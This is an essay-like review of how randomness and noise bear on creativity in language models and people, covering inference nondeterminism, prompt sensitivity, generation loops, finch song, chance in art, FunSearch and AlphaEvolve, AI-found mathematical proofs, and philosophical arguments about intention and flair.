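Even at temperature zero, when a model uses no random numbers, rounding can make its answers differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, responded 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at that setting. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

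The order of calculations can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of $10^{20}$. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of calculations, so the number of other people using the service acts as noise.

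Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for its own version. That version can also repeat an answer at higher temperatures if the user fixes the seed.

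To study what happens before two answers diverge, Jaca and colleagues made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They set the model to always choose the most likely token. In about 90 percent of the pairs they compared, the two runs began with the same tokens. The difference remained internal to the network, and sometimes shrank, until it changed which token the model chose. After that, the two texts quickly diverged.

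Because the gap grows in jumps, the exponential formula fits it poorly. Jaca and colleagues therefore also use the first-divergence time, the number of tokens until two runs first produce different ones. They conclude that the model operates near the edge of chaos. Some of its layers amplify small differences, while others keep the signals within bounds.

This is good evidence that tiny differences can change a whole text, at least in one small model. But first-divergence time doesn't show whether the plot changed or only the wording. For example, the first split in the Feynman answers didn't change the facts, because Queens is part of New York City.

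### Do small changes to the prompt bring new ideas?

Rewording a request or changing its layout disturbs a model much more than rounding does. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) uses the term "prompt sensitivity" for large differences in output caused by minor or seemingly irrelevant changes to the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats extreme sensitivity to harmless rewording as well established.

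Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of models' apparent sensitivity to the wording of instructions comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with twelve versions of the instructions for each set. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the twelve versions when a rigid program scored the answers, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rigid program had often marked correct answers wrong.

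But average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Hua and colleagues also had people check 50 questions from each set. For 73 percent of these questions, the answers to all twelve versions were judged equally right or equally wrong. For the other 27 percent, the answer to at least one version was judged differently, though some of these differences may be mistakes by the people checking.

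These tests can't detect new ideas, because each question has a correct answer. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used an open-ended task instead. They asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, wording the request as ten prompts and collecting 100 answers to each prompt from each model. A program scored the originality of the ideas. The table shows how much of the variation each factor explained.

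| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeating the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

(The rest comes from particular combinations of model and prompt.)

The 36 percent doesn't measure noise sensitivity, because only four of the ten prompts had minor changes, such as reordered information or added spelling errors. Five used a deliberate strategy, such as giving the model a highly creative persona. A persona specifies what kind of answer to give, so it isn't noise. The program also tended to give longer ideas higher scores.

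*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that standing instructions to think "outside-the-box" made models' answers only slightly more original and varied, but the answers still varied far less than people's.

### Loops that settle down

Small differences can also disappear when a system works on its own output. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a sentence, a second model describe the picture, and the first draw a new picture from the description. They ran this loop 700 times for 100 rounds each, using 100 very different opening sentences and seven temperatures for the describing model. One run began with a sentence about a prime minister studying papers about a peace deal. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, and the last showed a luxurious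 red room.

Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into twelve groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. They call the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures caused larger changes between rounds, with an average distance between descriptions of about 0.22 at the highest settings and 0.13 at the lowest. But the same motifs appeared at every temperature. Other combinations of four image generators and four describing models converged similarly.

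Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports that in loops of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds, but some suddenly switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later.

Hintze and colleagues chose the number twelve by a rule of thumb, and the sorting method divides any collection into as many groups as the researcher requests, so the number shouldn't be taken too literally. Some groups are also broad, such as domestic scenes and food. The instructions may have pushed the pictures toward these subjects, since they asked for "vivid, artistic" descriptions of at most 50 words. Still, the loops replaced their original subjects with stock ones, so they were neither faithful to the originals nor inventive.

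*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in text. Eight models paraphrased sentences, then paraphrased the results, for fifteen rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two forms. In one example, the opening of a sentence switched between "In this way" and "In this manner". Dynamical systems researchers call such a cycle an attractor, a pattern that a process settles into from many starting points.

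Wang and colleagues measured the cycling by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier and calculating the share of the text that would have to change to turn one into the other. They subtracted the average share from 1, so a value of 1 means every version is identical to the one two rounds before it. For paragraphs, the value was 0.77 without interference. It fell only to 0.73 when the researchers replaced words with synonyms in 5 percent of the text after each round, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. Changing the prompt or alternating between models did not break the cycle. Raising the temperature made successive versions differ more, and beyond a certain point produced nonsense.

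The method favoured repetition because each round produced ten candidates and kept the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. Because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, this experiment can show a lack of variety in wording but not in ideas. A related problem affects research on the telephone game, in which each model passes a message to the next. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to relay the text as accurately as possible may make the results artificially stable.

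### When the surface changes and the structure doesn't

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite change a small program 300 times in a row, and accepted every valid change, useful or not. They counted the different programs and the different skeletons. A skeleton is a program's structure without its details. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard on the right, move forward, otherwise turn left".

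Across 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, the typical chain visited only about ten skeletons, and 87 percent of chains visited fewer than twenty. A conventional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code visited about 143, so the programming language allowed much more variety.

Asking the model for "exploratory modifications" led to 140 skeletons on average, while asking for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. The model may simply have been following instructions in the second case, but Gurkan and colleagues also found that prompts with similar meanings could give very different results. The model was therefore sensitive to the wording of the instruction, even though repeated changes to the program mostly led back to the same few structures.

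Convergence isn't inevitable either. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on visited up to 225 skeletons, while Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as one. Each model had only one run per prompt, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the gap is large. This doesn't show that the more varied programs were better, because nobody tested what they did. Random code scored well above the typical chain on this measure for the same reason that random nouns did well on the Divergent Association Task.

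### Measuring wording and ideas separately

Comparing one disturbed answer with one undisturbed answer can be misleading, because two undisturbed answers may differ just as much. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o mini continue its own text for 30 rounds and grouped the endings by meaning. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35 percent of the time. Inserting up to 400 tokens of new text raised the figure to at most about 67 percent, so the insertion accounted for only about 32 percentage points.

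Many of those changes did not last. When memory was limited to the latest 12,000 characters, only about 36 percent of runs with the largest of these insertions left their original group and were still outside it at the end. When the model had access to the whole history, longer insertions of about 1,500 tokens raised the share to between 75 and 80 percent.

An experimenter can apply the same correction to a single request by collecting many answers to the original prompt and many to slightly altered versions. A suitable measure of noise sensitivity is then

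$$S=\bar d(U,D)-\tfrac12\left[\bar d(U,U)+\bar d(D,D)\right]$$

where $U$ is the undisturbed group, $D$ is the disturbed group, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between two different answers drawn from the groups in brackets. The second part subtracts the variation that each group has anyway.

For wording, $d$ can be the share of characters that must change to turn one answer into the other. "Time is a river" and "Time is a diver" differ by one character in fifteen, so $d$ is about 0.07. For ideas, raters who don't know which group each answer came from can sort the answers by main idea, and $d$ is 0 if two answers have the same main idea and 1 if they don't. By this measure, the river and diver sentences are at distance 1, while "Time is a river" and "The years flow past like a stream" are at distance 0.

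Suppose that two undisturbed answers express different ideas 35 percent of the time, two disturbed answers 37 percent of the time, and an undisturbed and a disturbed answer 40 percent of the time. The sensitivity of the ideas is then 4 percentage points (40 minus the average of 35 and 37), even if every answer is worded differently.

To find out whether the disturbance is useful, raters would also have to judge the quality of the ideas without knowing where they came from. They would need to compare them with ideas from an equal number of extra answers to the original prompt, because asking again also produces new ideas. The typos help only if a hundred prompts containing them yield more good ideas than a hundred repeats of the original.

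## Do people and animals create with noise, and what does selection add?

According to the parity argument, human creation may depend on chance too. If it does, and people still count it as creation, then depending on chance can't by itself disqualify a machine. The argument is a response to people who deny that machines can be creative, who often object that a machine's poem looks like an accident if a different random seed would have produced a different poem.

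This argument removes one objection but doesn't show that any machine is creative, since a slot machine depends on chance too. Critics can still say that people have something machines lack, such as intentions or judgement. The argument also works only if human creation depends on chance, which psychologists have argued about since 1960.

### Are human ideas blind?

In 1960, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works rather like evolution. The mind produces variations, tests them and keeps the few that pass. He called this blind variation and selective retention. A search is blind if the searcher can't tell beforehand which attempts will succeed, so it doesn't have to be random. For example, counting up from 51 to solve Turing's number puzzle is a blind search that involves no chance.

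One objection is that people's guesses are guided. A chemist looking for a new glue doesn't try orange juice. Robert Sternberg, another psychologist, argued that experts' knowledge steers them toward promising ideas before any testing begins. Kirsh (2014), in *The importance of chance and interactivity in creativity*, instead objects that evolution can only keep or reject a variation, whereas a skilled person can work on almost any chance event until it becomes useful.

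Dean Keith Simonton, who has defended Campbell's theory for decades, replied that blindness comes in degrees. In papers from the early 2010s, he scored the creativity of an idea as

$$c=(1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the thinker comes up with the idea at the start, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how far the thinker knew that in advance. All three run from 0 to 1. If an engineer's repair works perfectly ($u=1$) but $p$ and $v$ were both 0.9, it scores 0.01. With $p$ and $v$ at 0.1, an equally good repair scores 0.81. A useless idea scores zero however unlikely it was.

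The formula allows for expertise, but by definition it gives an idea a lower creativity score if its creator knew in advance that it would work. No evidence could therefore show that the most creative ideas are the guided ones. A physicist would also lose credit for understanding beforehand why her idea would work.

Picasso left dozens of dated sketches for *Guernica*, and in 2007 Simonton reported that they did not get steadily closer to the finished painting. Picasso kept trying things that he later dropped. Blind variation would produce this pattern, but a painter with a good sense of direction also abandons ideas that don't work.

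The parity argument can hold under either outcome. A language model's random draws are also guided, by the scores it computes for each token. If guidance makes human guesses more than accidents, a critic needs to explain why the model's guidance doesn't count.

### Young birds that babble

The clearest evidence that an animal has specialised biological machinery for producing variation comes from zebra finches. A young male memorises the song of an adult tutor, then babbles for weeks, varying the pitch, length and order of his syllables from one attempt to the next. By adulthood he sings nearly the same song every time.

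In a study reported in 2005, Bence Ölveczky, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee injected a drug into a brain region called LMAN in babbling young birds, temporarily blocking nerve impulses there. The birds kept singing, but the variability largely disappeared, and their song became almost as repetitive as an adult's. When the drug wore off, the variability came back. Poor vocal control therefore does not fully explain the babbling, because the birds could sing consistently as soon as the input from LMAN stopped.

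The variability also seems to be necessary. In 1984, Sarah Bottjer and colleagues found that destroying the same region in young birds stopped their songs from developing properly, while adults with the same damage kept the songs they already had.

A later experiment found that a bird's variation isn't always blind. In 2009 Andalman and Fee played an unpleasant burst of sound whenever a bird sang a certain syllable on the wrong side of a pitch threshold. Over the day, the bird shifted its pitch to avoid the sound. When the researchers then silenced LMAN, the pitch moved part of the way back. LMAN had been biasing the song toward what had recently worked, instead of varying it evenly in both directions as before. This is closer to Sternberg's view than to purely random variation.

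The finch is not being creative in the full sense, because it is trying to copy its tutor's song, though its early attempts may be new to it. The experiments show that a nervous system can have a dedicated source of variation and use it to learn, but not whether that variation is random at its source. An observer outside the brain would have as much trouble telling random variation from the output of a fixed rule as Turing's observer had with the digits of π.

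### Shuffling letters

Kirsh used a game like Scrabble to test how useful chance is to people. Twenty-six people saw seven letters, such as ETCUSFA, and had three minutes to call out as many words of three to seven letters as they could. In some rounds the tiles stayed fixed. In others the player could drag them with a mouse, or press a button that shuffled them at random.

| Tiles | Average number of words |
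|---|---|
| Shuffled at random | 18.88 |
| Moved by hand | 17.67 |
| Fixed | 16.56 |

Players found 14 percent more words when the tiles were shuffled than when they were fixed, and 7 percent more than when they moved the tiles by hand. All the differences were statistically significant, and 92 percent of the players did better with shuffling than with fixed tiles.

The shuffled letters hardly ever spelled a word. Kirsh thinks they worked as hints, and that this makes the process different from Campbell's, in which chance supplies the candidates themselves. A jumble that put F next to A might make someone think of "fast" without spelling it. Weaker players pressed the button more often. Those in the bottom third pressed it about 94 times a round, roughly once every two seconds, compared with about 48 times for those in the top third.

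Kirsh also says that random shuffling covers more of the possibilities than a person's habits would. His results don't support this very well, because he predicted that shuffling would bring more rare words and it didn't. A simpler explanation is that pressing a button is quicker than dragging tiles, so players saw more arrangements. He would have needed a button that went through arrangements in a fixed order to separate the effect of speed from that of chance.

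He more or less concedes that such a button might do as well. A crossword solver may get useful hints from stock-market symbols passing on television, even though the symbols repeat in a regular cycle. They help because they are unrelated to the crossword, which makes them random in Boden's relative sense.

### Noise in the brain

Letter tiles are outside the head, but Sæbø and Brovold (2024), in *On the stochastics of human and artificial creativity*, argue that thinking itself has a random component. They compare a train of thought to a method statisticians use to draw samples, in which a program takes a random step from its current value, checks how well the new value fits a target, and then accepts or rejects it. Short steps resemble concentration, where each thought stays close to the last. Long steps reach more distant ideas, most of which fail the check.

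Neurons sometimes fire spontaneously, and Sæbø and Brovold suggest that this causes the longer jumps. This is plausible, but the comparison with sampling doesn't test it. An observer could describe a fully deterministic mind in the same terms if they didn't know enough to predict its next thought.

Tim Palmer, an Oxford physicist known for his work on weather prediction, developed a more specific hypothesis with Michael O'Shea in 2015 and in his own 2020 paper. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is less than a billionth of a watt for each of its roughly 86 billion neurons. The fibres that carry signals between neurons are often very thin, which saves energy and space, but a thin fibre has few of the molecular gates that let a signal through. Heat makes individual gates open and close at random, and when a fibre has only a few gates, each one has more effect on the signal.

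Palmer then supposes that the brain uses its energy in two ways. In concentrated work, it gives a lot of energy to a small set of neurons, which makes them reliable. In a relaxed state, it spreads the energy thinly over many neurons, and noise can affect whether they fire. On this view, creative work alternates between the two states. For example, an idea might come during a walk and be checked carefully later at a desk.

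Some of this has decent support from physiology. Simon Laughlin's group at Cambridge calculated in 2005 that if nerve fibres were thinner than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, random gate openings would set off so many false signals that the fibres would be useless. But that calculation doesn't show that noise affects ideas. For the link to creativity, Palmer relies mostly on stories of scientists whose solutions came while they were resting, and on the success of computer methods that use randomness to escape from poor solutions.

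A direct test would have to change only the noise in people's neurons and measure the effect on their ideas. In the closest experiment, which Javier Peña and colleagues published in 2019, volunteers who received a weak, randomly varying current through the scalp did better on some creativity tests than volunteers who received a sham treatment. But the current may have worked by making neurons more likely to fire rather than by adding noise, so the result is slight support at best for Palmer's hypothesis.

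### John Cage tosses coins

Artists have used chance openly, so the parity argument doesn't depend on findings from neuroscience. For the piano piece *Music of Changes* (1951), John Cage drew up charts with 64 cells each, containing sounds, durations and degrees of loudness. Half the cells in the charts of sounds were silences. He tossed three coins six times to select one of the 64 figures of the *I Ching*, and its number determined which cell he used. He repeated the tosses for each element of the music, then wrote out the result in exact notation.

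Cage wanted music free of his own taste and memory, so he accepted the results of his coin tosses. But the tosses could select only what he had already allowed when he filled in the charts, as with the notes in Hodgson's jazz program.

Kirsh describes a different use of chance by the choreographer Wayne McGregor. McGregor might ask dancers to pick six curves or structures in the studio and trace them with arbitrary parts of the body, for example by tracing the outline of a ceiling lamp with the tailbone. Over the next few weeks, he and the dancers keep some of the resulting movements and alter and combine them. Chance influences the finished dance far less than it does Cage's score.

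If *Music of Changes* is a creative work, then chance can determine the particular notes of a creative work. A critic can still reply that Cage, unlike a language model, decided to use chance. Nobody decides to have noisy neurons, so noise in the brain would make a stronger case for parity between people and language models than Cage's coin tosses do, if anyone could establish its role in creativity.

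### Three thousand attempts

McGregor could afford to begin with awkward movements because he would discard most of them later. Suppose that each attempt at some problem succeeds with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The chance that 3,000 attempts include at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.95$$

If each attempt has a small probability $p$ of producing a good idea, about $3/p$ independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one. With enough attempts, a very unreliable source of ideas can therefore be almost certain to yield a good one, provided that someone can recognise it.

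That condition is demanding. Among 3,000 attempts, the expected result is 3 successes and 2,997 failures. If a test passes every success but also 1 percent of failures, it lets through 3 good ideas and about 30 bad ones, so only 9 percent of the ideas it passes are good. Making ten times as many attempts would give 30 good ideas and about 300 bad ones, which leaves that share unchanged. If the test wrongly passes only one failure in 10,000, the share rises to 91 percent.

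Repeated attempts also help less when they aren't independent. If a model has a 0.002 chance per attempt on half of all problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 0.001, but 3,000 attempts will solve only about half the problems instead of 95 percent. A model that keeps comparing time to a river has this weakness, because repeating the request doesn't help when the good answer lies outside the model's usual output.

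### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Thaler's Creativity Machine paired a noisy network with a critic that had learned to score its output. In December 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which used a language model in place of the noisy network and an exact test in place of the learned critic.

One of their problems was to make a cap set as large as possible. There are 6,561 lists of eight numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. Three of these lists form a line if, in every position, their numbers are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of these lists that contains no line.

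A person first writes a short program that builds a cap set by going through the lists in order of priority, adding each one unless it would complete a line. The language model writes only the part that assigns the priorities. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of that part from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the worse one first. The model then writes a new version. The system runs it, scores it by the size of the resulting set, and stores it with its score, or discards it if it crashes or takes too long. This cycle repeats on the order of a million times. Several populations evolve separately so that one early success doesn't take over all of them. From time to time, the system wipes out the worse half of the populations and restarts them from the best programs in the others.

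FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, while the largest previously known had 496. Checking such a set is trivial compared with finding it, because any two lists determine the third list that would complete their line. A program only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third list is never in the set.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on the same principle with stronger models. It can change whole programs instead of one small part, and it starts with tests that need little computation, saving the more demanding ones for candidates that pass. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. On about 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result on roughly three quarters and improved on it on roughly a fifth.

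Its developers also switched parts of the system off. The results got worse when the model always worked from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and when only a small language model made the proposals, so selection and the quality of the proposals both contributed. Selection in these systems also shapes what the model proposes next, because each survivor goes into a later prompt. Kirsh's complaint that evolution leaves no room for reworking a variation doesn't apply to them, since the model reworks old programs at every step.

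### Proofs that nobody had

Both systems improved constructions that a program could score. By late 2026, AI models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from Leslie Valiant's work in the late 1970s.

The conjecture VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. Both have a term for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, so a ten-by-ten grid gives 3,628,800 terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut. If VP ≠ VNP, the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications.

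As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that for an $n$-by-$n$ grid, the number of operations must be at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

where the Ω hides a constant factor. This outgrows every fixed power of $n$. Such a power can be written as $n^c=2^{c\log n}$, and leaving the constant aside, $(\log n)^{4/3}$ is larger than $c\log n$ as soon as $\log n$ exceeds $c^3$. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

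The proofs are new in human history and undoubtedly valuable, and they did not follow the approach specialists had planned. A long-running programme had aimed to separate the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry, but Computational Complexity notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. It splits the problem into two cases and settles one by diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". In Boden's terms, this looks like an unfamiliar combination of known ideas, though the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur says it went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had.

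The companies have disclosed little about how the models found the proofs. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. Neither account gives the number of failed attempts or the amount of random sampling the model used. So although the proofs are excellent evidence that a machine can produce something new and valuable, we can learn almost nothing from them about the role of noise.

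The timing is weak evidence that the proofs did not depend on extreme luck. The two releases came about four hours apart, and Aaronson's first impression was that the techniques were similar. If each proof had required an extremely lucky draw, two companies would have been unlikely to get one on the same day. It is more likely that both models had become good enough to find the proof without such luck, although shared training material or news of a rival's progress could also explain the close timing.

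In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort involved roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. Scientific American reports that it built on an approach originally developed by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

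In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that the model had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it received, which would mean that it received more than 3,700. The 372 are therefore a selected sample. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, so most were not picked from thousands of restarts on the same problem. But an agent can try and abandon many approaches in a single run.

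Mathematics suits this kind of work because proofs can be checked so reliably. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and that the result included 17.4 million lines of Lean. No person could read that much code attentively, but a computer can check it and will almost never accept an invalid proof.

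However, a test selects only for what it measures. One of the October results was a proof of the unique games conjecture, on which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which she called the proof's central construction "completely new" and "alien craziness", and said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so that test would not have favoured a proof that was easier to learn from.

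### Does it matter who selects?

Under the standard definition of creativity, selection can turn noise into something creative, because only the result counts. It is less clear that the selection itself is creative, since some kinds, such as checking proofs in Lean, take no imagination.

One way to divide the work between the model, the test and the noise is to count yes-or-no choices. Picking one candidate out of 1,000 is equivalent to about 10 such choices, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If a random string of symbols has a one in a trillion chance of solving a problem, and each of a model's proposals has a one in a thousand chance, then the model does the equivalent of about 30 choices and the test does the last 10. (For a long proof, random symbols would have a far smaller chance than one in a trillion, so the model's share would be larger.) The noise supplies none of these 40 choices, since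 it favours no candidate over another, but without it the candidates would all be the same and the test would have nothing to choose between.

For Sæbø and Brovold, the truly creative act is to change the standards by which one looks for new ideas and judges them. FunSearch can't do this, because a person wrote its scoring rule and the system never revises it. This is a real limitation, similar to Bundy's point about programmers who build the higher-level space. But requiring all creativity to change the standards is too strict. Valiant posed the question about the permanent, and the rules for what counts as a proof are much older, so a person who proved VP ≠ VNP would also be working to other people's standards.

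The selecting and the proposing also don't have to be done by the same individual. The finch does both, comparing its song with its memory of the tutor's. But T. S. Eliot let Ezra Pound cut large parts of *The Waste Land*, and few people think the poem is less creative for it. Using an outside editor may change who deserves the credit, but it doesn't make the remaining lines less new or less good.

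The result of selection depends far more on what the selector can recognise than on who or what the selector is. Someone could generate 3,000 lists of ten nouns and keep the one with the highest score on the Divergent Association Task. This search would be as thorough as a search for proofs, but the winning list would very probably look like nouns picked at random from a dictionary.

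## Can something be creative without intending to be?

The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone walking through a studio who knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, quote Gaut's verdict: "You would not be creative, since the painting was purely the product of luck." The picture is new and valuable, which is all the standard definition of creativity requires. If Gaut is right, creativity requires something more, and the obvious candidate is intention, since the person was not trying to paint anything.

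The visitor had no aim and no control over the paint, paid no attention to the result, and had no prospect of repeating it. Most philosophers in this dispute agree that the visitor was not creative, but they disagree about which of these facts explains why, and the case alone can't settle the question.

Random sampling raises the same problem. Suppose a language model gets the same request for a poem 100 times, with a different random seed each time, and produces 97 dull poems and three excellent ones. The three may be lucky accidents of the seed, or the occasional successes of a competent but uneven poet.

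### Why intention seems necessary

Under the intentional agency condition, only a being acting on its own intentions can be creative. Pearson and colleagues, who coined the name, take "intentions" to mean goals that the being consciously represents and desires.

Many cases like Gaut's support the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a snowboarder whose tracks happen to form a pleasing pattern visible only from high above. In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard compares an oyster that makes a new and beautiful pearl with a jeweller who designs a brooch around it. Brainard also imagines a canvas covered in splashes and swirls. You might call it creative if you learned that Jackson Pollock painted it, but probably not if you learned it was a cloth protecting the floor under somebody's mural.

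In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes (2018) argue that such reactions arise because "creative" is a term of praise, and people don't deserve praise for things they are not responsible for. As evidence, they offer "That sunset is creative", which sounds like nonsense even though sunsets are often beautiful, and "Guernica is creative, but no one is responsible for it", which sounds like a contradiction.

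Paul and Stokes also think that anyone who calls a product creative is making a claim, at least implicitly, about how it came about. Someone who has to explain why Pollock's *White Light* is creative, for example, will probably describe how Pollock worked: the canvas on the floor, the thrown and dripped paint, the wish to record his own gestures. Their 2021 article, *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, introduces a rising artist who makes pictures at the request of fans, and only then reveals that the artist is a computer program. They expected readers to go on finding the pictures lovely or serene, but to hesitate to call the program creative.

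In their most ambitious argument, Paul and Stokes imagine a world whose people produce the equivalents of our artworks and inventions by pure instinct, as easily as we breathe. They say that nothing in that world is creative. They admit that none of their arguments is conclusive alone. This one depends entirely on the reader sharing their intuition, so it gives anyone who would call those people creative no reason to reconsider.

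The argument from praise is better, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Praising a nurse for honesty gives the nurse credit, but we can praise a peach for its sweetness without giving it any. If calling something creative always gives someone credit, creativity requires someone responsible. If it can also be like praising the peach, a poem can be creative even though nobody deserves credit for it.

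The sunset example doesn't show which of these is right. Pearson and colleagues point out that people call evolution creative, including experts who know that evolution intends nothing. If the sunset sentence were nonsense because sunsets lack intentions, calling evolution creative should sound just as odd. Paul and Stokes could answer that this use of "creative" is only a metaphor, like calling a river lazy.

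Under the intentional agency condition, a model without intentions would not be creative even if all 100 poems were excellent.

### Flair, curiosity and caring

Gaut holds that creativity requires flair as well as a purpose. *Can AI Create with Flair?* (Helliwell, 2026) describes the four parts of flair and the cases that led Gaut to them.

| What flair requires | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|
| A relevant purpose | The visitor who spills the paints |
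| Some understanding or skill | Someone who mechanically tries every combination |
| Judgement in applying any rules | Someone who paints by numbers |
| Evaluation of the work | A chimpanzee who goes on adding paint until the trainer takes the picture away |

Gaut allows for chance, describing serendipity as "the skilful use of chance, not pure luck". His example of mechanical search is Charles Goodyear, who mixed raw rubber with one material after another. Helliwell thinks this is a poor example, because Goodyear discovered vulcanisation by dropping a mixture onto a hot surface, which looks more like the spilled paint.

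The model that generated the 100 poems is like the chimpanzee in that someone else has to pick out the good ones. But the model also generates the marker that ends each poem, so nobody has to stop it the way someone has to take the page away from the chimpanzee.

Brainard defines creativity as successful exploration. The exploration has to be deliberate, it can't follow a formula, and the explorer has to learn something from it. By this standard, sampling 100 poems from a model is not creative, because the model learns nothing from writing them. Its weights stay fixed, and each poem starts afresh from the same request. An engineer could change that by putting the earlier drafts into the model's input. It is harder to see how to give the model curiosity, which Brainard requires in another paper, *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* (2025).

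No such change could meet the condition that the philosopher and cognitive scientist Hanne De Jaegher sets for creativity. In *Information and data will never deliver creativity*, De Jaegher argues that creativity arises because things matter to a living being, which has needs and desires and has to keep itself alive. AI is not alive, so nothing matters to it. The article describes a radio interview in which the Dutch musician Eric de Jong played a Baroque song and then revealed that AI had made it. De Jong welcomed the song as evidence that human music is more generic than people think. De Jaegher thinks creativity has more to do with the kind of life he had described earlier. As a small boy, he heard a piece by Bach on the radio and tried to write down names he couldn't spell, and his mother took him to buy the record the same day.

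Caring about something plausibly explains why people start writing poems and keep revising them. But De Jaegher needs the stronger claim that creativity requires caring. FunSearch found a larger cap set than any previously known, and De Jaegher can consistently deny that this was creative because, on this view, nothing matters to FunSearch. But then whether a work is creative depends on a fact about its maker's life, and no quality of the work could show whether it was.

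### Can a machine have flair?

Gaut doubted in 2010 that computers could be creative, because he thought creativity requires some understanding, and the philosopher John Searle had argued that computers handle symbols without understanding them. Helliwell replies that Gaut sometimes asks only for either understanding or skill, and that skill is easier for a machine to have. Gaut himself describes a skill as an accomplishment that not everybody shares and that people can learn and practise. It needn't come with understanding; great athletes, for example, don't always make good coaches.

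Much of Helliwell's case rests on generative adversarial networks, image generators built from two competing networks. One turns random numbers into pictures. The other scores how likely each picture is to belong to the training set, and the scores guide changes to the first. Every picture still starts from random numbers, but after training it comes from chance combined with skill rather than pure luck.

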